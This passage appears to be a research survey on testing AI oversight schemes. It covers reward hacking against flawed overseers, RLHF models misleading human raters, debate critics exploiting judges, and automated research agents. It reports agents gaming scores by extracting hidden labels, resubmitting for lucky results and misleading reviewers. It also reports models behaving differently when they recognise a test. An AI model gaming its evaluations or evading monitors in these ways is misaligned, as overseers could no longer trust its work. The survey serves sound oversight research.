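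Model strength is worth varying because a stronger model may find errors that a weaker one misses. Many researchers expect the gap in ability between model and overseer to determine how quickly a scheme fails. Wang tested this with two comparisons chosen in advance, each between two pairings of a judge and a model. If the gap determined the outcome, the judge with the larger advantage over its model should have lasted at least as long as the other judge. In both comparisons it failed sooner, in one of them 3.5 times sooner. The study's twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the results provide little evidence about overseers much weaker than the model. They do suggest varying the overseer and the model separately, since two tests with the same gap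 can end very differently.

### Rewarding the model for fooling the overseer

If a model never exploits an overseer's errors in training, the overseer may make few errors, or the model may not have found them in that run. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to distinguish these cases by giving the model an incentive to find the errors. It adds a reward for outputs that the flawed overseer scores higher than a flawless reference overseer does. A related proposal is to have a separate team search for the worst behaviour that a scheme would let through.

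The task is a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. The model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses before it stops.

The overseers are short programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimates how similar two of them are to the clue. Both tend to overrate the clues. The study compares three schemes:

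- With no assistance, the overseer estimates the score from the clue.
- In consultancy, the model lists the words it expects the program to guess, and the overseer decides whether all of them will be guessed.
- In the critique scheme, a second model, which trains alongside the first, claims that the program will guess a particular bad word too early. The overseer only checks these claims.

The table gives results without and with the added incentive, at a strength of 0.75.

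| Scheme and overseer | True score | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance, flawless | 3.29 → 3.29 | 100% → 100% |
| No assistance, negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| No assistance, biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Consultancy, negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy, biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Critiques, negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Critiques, biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

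Without the incentive, negligence seems to lose about half a word per game. With it, the loss is more than one and a half words, but the score the unassisted negligent overseer gives drops only from 4.22 to 4.00. During training without the incentive, the true score tends to level off while the overseer's score keeps rising. With the incentive, the true score rises at first and then falls.

Accuracy alone can mislead here. A third overseer skips some of the good words and so underrates the clues. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 66% when the researchers added the incentive, because the model had got worse and the overseer's low estimates were more often right.

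It took a larger incentive to make consultancy fail than to make the unassisted overseer fail, so by that measure consultancy was more robust. The researchers also replaced the language model with a search that tried eight random clues and kept the best. With the incentive and a negligent overseer, the search lowered the true score to 1.12 without assistance and 1.09 with consultancy. Consultancy's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the language model's failure to find the overseer's errors. The researchers suspect that the search partly exploited noise in the guessing program, so the comparison isn't conclusive. They also note that scores still seemed to be improving when their training runs ended.

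Critiques protected the negligent overseer from both the model and the search. This follows from the design, because the overseer only checks claims about bad words and never has to look for the words itself. Neither consultancy nor critiques corrects a biased overseer. A reader commented under the study that a critic in this game can't be too persuasive, since the strongest critique is always true. In an argument about code, however, a critic might raise convincing objections to a sound change.

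The added incentive needs an overseer that makes no mistakes during training, so the company could use it only in a test with known answers. It is still an easy way to find out whether a good result depended on the model not trying very hard.

### People who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write short programs, using automatic substitutes for human ratings as the reward. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

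For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that people approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. These shares cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

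Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. On the programs from their own training, it did no better than chance.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never received the stories. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward couldn't depend on whether it did, so training could only teach it to sound correct. The training also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

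Chandna and colleagues reran the story experiment with one of the two reward models. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but not the whole difference between the two studies.

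Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because human raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention this. They didn't repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the other story experiment, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

People did approve more wrong answers from these models. But the reward for the stories couldn't depend on the truth, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. Before training, experimenters should check that the model has enough information to find the right answer and that the overseer gives right answers higher scores on average.

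### Training with debate

An opponent in a debate has a reason to point out errors that an overseer would otherwise reward. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but the debates in the earlier sections involved no training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first evidence that training debaters makes judges more accurate. Their debaters argued for assigned answers, though, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model trained this way gives better answers of its own.

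In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answer. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, as both a solver and a critic of the solutions. A weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique.

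In the baseline, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain at the peak less important than the fact that accuracy held up afterwards. An evaluator who compared only the best saved version of each model would have missed that later difference.

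They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The baseline then failed sooner, and debate protected the judge less. Adding a rebuttal from the solver recovered much of the loss, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

The comparison is limited because it pools four debate runs that used different settings, and it has three baseline runs and only one run with correct answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent about half of their training on the critic, so the solver had received less training after the same number of steps. Some of the apparent stability could therefore reflect slower training. But when Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither was clearly improving after about 40% of the run, which is evidence against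 this explanation. Plotting accuracy against KL divergence would be a better check.

The result also depends on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the work that the solver's accuracy collapsed. It did not collapse when critiques were limited to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. But a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

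#### A second study with a less encouraging result

Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate in mathematics, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by raising unfounded objections. Carro and colleagues, who review both studies, call debate a promising training method but consider exploitation of the judge an unsolved problem.

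The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a solver can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose half of the solutions are correct at the start, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time. Later, 80% of the solutions are correct, but the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then right 43% of the time, but training still favours correct solutions because they are six times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's errors were instead to accept wrong solutions. As a judge comes to accept nearly everything, training rewards correct solutions less and less over wrong ones.

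The critic's behaviour matters more if the developer keeps the critic after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to discard it and use only the solver's first answer, so they mostly don't mind if the critic argues dishonestly, provided the solver improves. The programmer's company could likewise keep only its coding model. But giving the trained critic to its reviewers would be risky, because the critic may have learned to talk people out of approving sound code.

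The studies also differ in that the judge's verdicts held up in one and deteriorated in the other. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the problems explains this. Their problems were hard for the model, whereas the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Most solutions to easy problems are correct, so a critic may gain little from finding real errors. The word limits, the stronger models and the different training methods could also be responsible. To find out, researchers could train the same models on easy and hard problems, with and without a word limit, and report the solver's accuracy alongside the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If the word limit protects the judge, the judge's verdicts should deteriorate on both sets of problems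 when the limit is removed.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, adding a critic usually helped, but selecting the most effective critiques gave almost no further benefit. Arcadia Alignment suggests that choosing among 20 solutions may put too little pressure on the judge for a better critic to matter. Its experiments also covered only 28 main questions, too few to detect a small benefit. Comparing training runs that use the same judge with no critic, an untrained critic or a trained critic would directly test whether training the critic helps.

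## Checking that a tuned method works on new data and larger models

Researchers adapt an oversight method to their test much as training adapts a model to its overseer. They try dozens of versions, score each one and keep the best. Some features of that version may improve oversight in general, while others may help only with the questions and models used in the test. Researchers can't tell which from the score, so they need to run the finished method on new questions and models.

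Weak-to-strong supervision provides good examples, because researchers who work on it tune their methods towards a single number, performance gap recovered (PGR).

### How the measure works and when it becomes unstable

As a formula, with the strong model trained on weak labels as the student and its accuracy after training on correct labels as the ceiling,

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

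With a weak supervisor that scores 60%, a student that scores 75% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the weak supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, an error of half a point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.25. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 0.06 in PGR if the gap is 20 points and 0.63 if it is two. Testing all three models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but the weak and ceiling scores contain errors too. Evaluators should report all three accuracies alongside PGR and be wary of averages that include datasets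 with tiny gaps.

The ceiling also has to be measured using the same method as the student. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to predict the text of chat replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This extra step improved both the student and the model trained on correct labels, so they measured a new ceiling. Suppose such a step raises the student from 75% to 77% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%. PGR rises from 0.75 to 0.85 if it is calculated with the old ceiling, but falls to 0.71 with the new one.

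### What the 2023 experiments left open

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in 2023 and used it to evaluate models from the GPT-4 family on 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Simply training on the weak labels often gave the largest students a PGR above 0.5 on the language datasets. On the chat replies, PGR was usually about 0.1. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size.

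No improvement worked on every task. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weak labels, raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap in size between supervisor and student was widest. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess, hardly helped on the language datasets and didn't help on the chat replies. Testing either method on only one kind of task would have been misleading.

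Burns and colleagues took some precautions against tuning their method to the models and datasets used to test it. On the language tasks, they adjusted settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held back GPT-4 and most of the other datasets. They also measured the effect of using the correct answers, which the method isn't supposed to see, to decide when to stop training. Stopping when the student did best against those answers raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.10, compared with choosing the stopping point by the weak labels.

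They also listed ways in which their set-up differs from people supervising a more capable AI system:

- A future model may be very good at predicting what people will say, and so may learn to copy its human supervisors' mistakes. The models in these experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small models. Larger students actually agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did.
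- The strong model's original training text contained human-level answers to many of these tasks, which may have made its knowledge easy to bring out. Superhuman knowledge might never appear in training text in that form.
- People's mistakes may be of different kinds from a small model's.

The first two differences probably make the results look too good. Burns and colleagues began to address the second by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a much stronger model that had never seen an image label. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet. They proposed testing the third difference by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models.

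### Agents that tuned the method themselves

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, assigned nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to improve PGR. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging solutions to mathematics problems, and judging programs. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and one out-of-distribution set that differed from it.

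The agents never saw the correct labels for the training or test data. They proposed methods, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. They could do this as often as they liked.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The difference is large, though the comparison is uneven because the agents put in more hours and could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

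Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods from the chat data to the other tasks, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the code score of the researchers' own best method. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, and those were much weaker on code.

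#### The attempt on a production model

The final test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

According to the full report, the method tested here had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data and was not the one that had scored 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless describes the tested method as the agents' most effective. It uses the strong model, before any training, to judge which of two replies is better. It also estimates how often the weak teacher is right on examples of that kind, then combines the two by Bayes' rule to produce a corrected label.

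Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher prefers reply B and is right on 60% of such examples. The combined probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only 52%, the combined probability is 42%, and the teacher's label stands.

On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they had it give a one-letter answer without reasoning first. If they are right, the trial is weak evidence against the method. It still shows that a method can depend on a signal that is much weaker in another setting.

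The half-point gain also can't be compared with the earlier PGRs, because the report gives no weak score or ceiling for the production test. If training on correct labels would have raised the score by only two points, a half-point gain would be a PGR of 0.25.

### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

Some agents found ways to score well without the weak teacher. On the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could label the solutions by counting answers. On the programming data, an agent sorted the programs by which language model had written them and learned which groups were more often correct. Another agent ran the programs. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers also used only the chat data to develop methods, and kept the mathematics and programming data for the transfer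 tests.

Wen and colleagues found that methods which exploited such shortcuts also did well on the second, out-of-distribution test set. For mathematics, this set used problems from a competition that the training data didn't draw on, and for code it used harder problems.

The likely reason is that the test sets changed only the problems. If the same language models write the candidate solutions for easy and hard problems, and one of those models is usually right, recognising that model's style helps on both sets. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it changes whatever the shortcut relies on, and the experimenter chose what to change without knowing about the shortcut.

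The programmer's company could make the same mistake with its test of 400 short programs. Suppose one contractor planted most of the faults and another wrote most of the sound programs. A method that recognises each contractor's work would also pass a second test set by the same two people, even if longer programs made that set look more demanding. Before calling a test set new, the company should write down what it still shares with the first, including who wrote the programs, who planted the faults, how the labels were checked and how the data was balanced.

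It can also run a deliberately limited baseline on both sets, such as a classifier given only the length, layout and variable names of each program. If the baseline scores 75% where guessing gives 50%, the data contains a shortcut, and a high score from the real method is not enough to show that it provides oversight. A baseline score near 50% is less informative, because a stronger baseline might still find a shortcut.

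### How repeated scoring used up the test set

A test set stops being fresh if developers can keep asking for scores on it, even if they never see the labels. Each score reveals something about the labels, and developers use that information when they keep the version that scores best. After enough rounds, they have tuned the method to the test set, even if they didn't mean to. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions.

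Choosing the best of many versions of a method can inflate its score through luck alone. Suppose 200 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 83.5% on average. With a 20-point gap between weak supervisor and ceiling, those extra 3.5 points would add 0.17 to PGR, but the gain would not carry over to new questions. Versions of one method tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but choosing in rounds can increase it. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training), kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Some agents also worked out individual hidden labels from how the score changed when they changed their predictions.

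Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the agents' tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, because agents with a looser limit used their submissions more carefully. A larger test set reduces how much of a method's score is due to luck, but it doesn't stop the method from fitting patterns that run through the whole dataset.

The 0.97 is therefore a development score. The 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code are better evidence about the method, even though the researchers could adjust its settings for those tasks.

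### Ten alignment failures and a stricter test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in August 2026, this one without weak supervisors. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train faults out of a small open model, one at a time. The ten faults included deception, flattering the user and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

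The agents scored each method on three to five public benchmarks for the fault in question. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (trained − untrained) / (perfect − untrained).

This resembles PGR, but the upper end is a perfect score rather than the score achieved by training on correct labels, so 0.8 here isn't comparable to 0.8 in the April study. The agents tuned for the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps scores 0, while one that closes 50% of each scores 50%.

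Chen and colleagues added several protections. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. For each fault, the researchers also withheld one benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmarks for all ten faults. For further tests, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the withheld benchmark. They point out that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. The final test used Petri, an automated auditor that invents situations and converses with the model over several turns. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times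 larger.

Each withheld benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks used for tuning, which limited how different it could be. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as separate mechanisms, so a fix for one was never tested on the other. For power seeking, the withheld benchmark was a set of different text adventure games from a collection the agents had already tuned on.

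#### Tuning on one benchmark

An extra experiment shows how much the variety of benchmarks mattered. One team of agents used a single benchmark to tune methods against prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three teams each tuned on one jailbreak benchmark. Their best methods improved results on that benchmark but, on average, hardly changed results on the others.

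Using several benchmarks didn't completely remove the problem. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' rankings. Petri scored deception from 1 to 10, with higher scores worse. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top method scored 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no measurable improvement outside the benchmarks. The agents may have made those further gains by fitting the benchmarks, or the small models may have been close to the best they could do. Chen and colleagues also note that improvement may have continued too slowly for the experiment to detect, since it covered only four methods per fault.

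#### Side effects

A method can make a model look safer by damaging it. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points and the method would still pass. The score for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

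Refusing more requests is another easy way to look safe. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed all the checks got 21.6.

The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

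#### The frontier checkpoint

Chen and colleagues also had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours the agents tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This result is impressive, but it isn't evidence of transfer. The agents tuned directly on the large model and used Petri as the score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's summary describes the winning data, about 2,400 examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but this compares a fix for ten audited faults with training that has to cover much more.

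#### Cheating and the limits that the researchers state

A second monitor, which read the agents' reasoning after each run, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved copying a benchmark's format into the training data, and eight involved misleading the reviewer, with some overlap. None of these attempts became a reported method.

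The figure counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of it, because the agents' bad intentions still tend to appear in their reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The published work doesn't report any test in which known cases of cheating were planted among the transcripts to measure what fraction the monitor catches.

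Chen and colleagues also note that benchmarks and Petri are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study covered faults that people already know how to measure, and the researchers cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that success on such work may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

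### Why transfer held in August and not in April

The results of the April and August studies differ less than they seem to. In April, the best method carried over to two new tasks but failed in production. The August study has no test equivalent to the production one, because the agents tuned directly on the frontier model.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents tuned on | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks per fault |
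| What counted as success on new data | A high PGR on a different task | Beating the untrained model on the same fault |
| Increase in model size | From 4 billion parameters to a production model | At most 4.7 times |
| Work on a frontier model | One method, brought from small models | More than 50 attempts on that model |

Tuning on several benchmarks is the best-supported explanation for the better transfer in August, because teams that tuned on only one benchmark failed under otherwise similar conditions. The standards for success also differed, since the August methods only had to beat an untrained model, whereas the April methods had to recover most of a gap on an unfamiliar task.

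The methods may matter too. Many of the August methods generate their training examples from whichever model they are correcting, so the data changes with the model. The method that failed in April needed the strong model to have firm preferences before training, which it lacked on the production data. But we can't tell from one failed trial with a suspected implementation problem whether this caused the failure.

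A more direct comparison would run the winning August methods from the small models, unchanged, on the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint. Researchers could also rerun the April production trial more fairly, using the method that scored 0.97 and letting the strong model reason before it states a preference. If the August methods failed on the checkpoint and the April method succeeded in that rerun, the original contrast would have come mostly from the tests.

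### An order for the tests

A team with a tuned method can start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones, changing a little more of the setup each time. Suppose the programmer's company has tuned a method for training its critic on the 400 short programs.

| Test | What the company changes | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New split | Programs from the same source that nobody scored during development | The recipe fitted accidents of the old questions |
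| New dataset | Programs by other people, with faults from another source | The recipe used traces of how the team built the data |
| New domain | Database settings or access rules instead of programs | The recipe depends on something particular to programs |
| New model size | Larger coding models and critics, at several sizes | The recipe relies on how small models behave |
| Production pipeline | The company's own models, data and training system | A signal that the recipe needs is missing, or the team applied it badly |

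Before each test, the company should freeze the method by writing down the code, the prompts, the settings, the rule for choosing a saved version of the model, the number of runs and the result that would count as a pass. For settings that have to change with the data or the model, it should freeze the procedure for choosing them, and that procedure can't use correct answers that wouldn't be available in real use. After the test, the company should report every run, including those that went badly.

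If the method fails a test, the company can repair it, but that test is then part of development. The repaired version has to be tested on new data of the same kind, so it is worth setting aside at least two datasets for each step. The company also needs new data if it compares six frozen methods and keeps the best, because it has used the test to choose the winner. Scoring the winner once on another dataset would give a fairer figure.

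The company needs to check for the side effects at every step, with enough questions to detect them. If the critic answers 80% of general programming questions correctly both before and after training, 200 questions give a margin of error of about 8 points for the change in accuracy, assuming independent errors. A 3-point margin would take about 1,400 questions. Using the same questions before and after training usually reduces the number needed.

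The production test changes several things at once, so a failure is hard to interpret. Two easy measurements beforehand would help. First, the company can check whether the signal that the recipe relies on is present. The April researchers could have done this by measuring how strongly the production model preferred one reply. Second, the company can train the production critic on a small set of changes that experts have labelled. If correct labels barely improve the critic, there is almost no gap for the recipe to recover, and the company can't learn much if the recipe fails.

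## Moving from constructed tests to real use

Even a test on the company's own models and training system uses cases that somebody prepared. If the critic passes every such test, the company still has to decide how much real review work to trust it with, and it wants to find the critic's mistakes before its customers do.

### Stages between a test and deployment

The company can approach real use in stages, and each one leaves something unknown.

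| Stage | What the company does | What it can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from real materials | Sets invented tasks in its real codebase, with its real tools and instructions | Whether the critic copes with large, untidy code | How often such faults occur, and whether the coding model behaves differently because it recognises a test |
| Replay of real records | Runs the critic on changes from past months | Whether it would have flagged known faults, and how early | What people and the coding model would have done after a warning |
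| Parallel running | Has the critic judge live changes, but shows nobody its verdicts | The number of alarms, the cost and the delay at real base rates | Whether reviewers would act on an alarm |
| Seeded faults in live work | Slips known faults into the review queue and removes them before release | Whether the critic and the reviewers together catch them on an ordinary day | The catch rate for faults nobody thought of |
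| Incident review | Traces each failure in use back through the review | Which assumption failed, and how long the failure went unnoticed | How common such failures are |

Replay can take two forms. If the company feeds the critic saved changes, the input is the same every time, but nothing reacts to the critic's warnings. If it restores the old codebase and has the coding model do the task again, the model can respond to a warning, but it may not repeat its original mistake. Both forms rely on faults the company already knows about.

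Parallel running brings in new cases, but somebody has to examine a sample of the changes that the critic passed, or the company will learn only about the changes that the critic flagged. Seeded faults also test the reviewers, who will probably look harder if the company tells them that the queue contains seeded faults. That extra alertness is part of the scheme if the company keeps seeding faults after the trial. If it stops, the catch rate from the trial will overstate the rate in later use.

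Operators of online services face a similar choice about how much to let an AI system do. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for such systems by how they were tested, and argue that claims about a system should not go beyond the highest stage of testing it has reached. One stage, the "canary", comes between parallel running and full use and limits the system to a narrow set of reversible actions. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production. Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence for systems with more authority because letting a system act exposes the service to the errors that the test should measure.

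They also treat promotion as reversible. If a system starts taking unsupported actions, for example, it should go back to parallel running. The company could adopt the same rule for its critic but would have more trouble applying it, because the critic's failures are harder to notice. A faulty change that the critic approves looks like any other approved change, while a failed automated repair usually leaves the website down.

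### When a model recognises the test

A coding model may behave better in a constructed test than in real use if it recognises the test. Suppose it cheats on 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will cheat on only 1% of them. An evaluator would underestimate the rate of cheating tenfold and have few examples of it on which to test the critic.

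One way to measure recognition is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. Another is to show a model a finished transcript and ask how realistic it looks. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests, so they had a judge compare transcripts instead. The judge sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and has to pick out the audit. They repeat this with a set of real transcripts and calculate the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly. If the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart, the rate would be about 50%.

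The audits used Petri, an automated auditor that normally has to invent the instructions, tools and code it presents to the model. Invented material often contains signs that the scenario is a test. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives), tool definitions and codebases, with an index, usage tips and tools for browsing it. They then ran 50 audits on five scenarios to see whether the model would cheat. In each scenario, the model had to fix a bug although one of the tests was impossible to pass, and the auditor told it not to alter the tests.

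The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Codebases less closely related to the task worked almost as well. But Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often, with a wide margin of error. Sonnet 4.5 may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may still have recognised most of the audits, since 32.8% is well short of 50%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

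Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one such scenario, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had an opportunity to prevent it. The win rate was close to zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario with more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it to 19.3%.

Some real situations also look like tests. When both transcripts in a pair were real, the Sonnet judge picked conversations containing harmful requests as the test more often than it picked ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A scenario may therefore have a low win rate only because it is unusual, so evaluators should compare it with real cases that are equally unusual.

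The win rate also differs from the rate at which the audited model recognises a test. The judge can compare two finished transcripts, while the model has only its own conversation and must act before it ends. There were also few real transcripts, with 25 of the first author's own coding sessions in one set and 30 conversations from three sources in the other. The library didn't improve audits of ordinary chat. But a company that wants to audit a coding model can easily supply real codebases and tool definitions, because it already has them.

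### Reviewers who thought the code was fine

Even with better materials, the company won't know how its reviewers will behave when nothing appears to be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment pointing out the problem. Participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

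Participants readily dealt with the blatant defects, which isn't surprising given the comment and the failed checks. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that an evaluator might measure:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked the work. Participants rated their confidence in the final code and their own thoroughness from 1 to 5.
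- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

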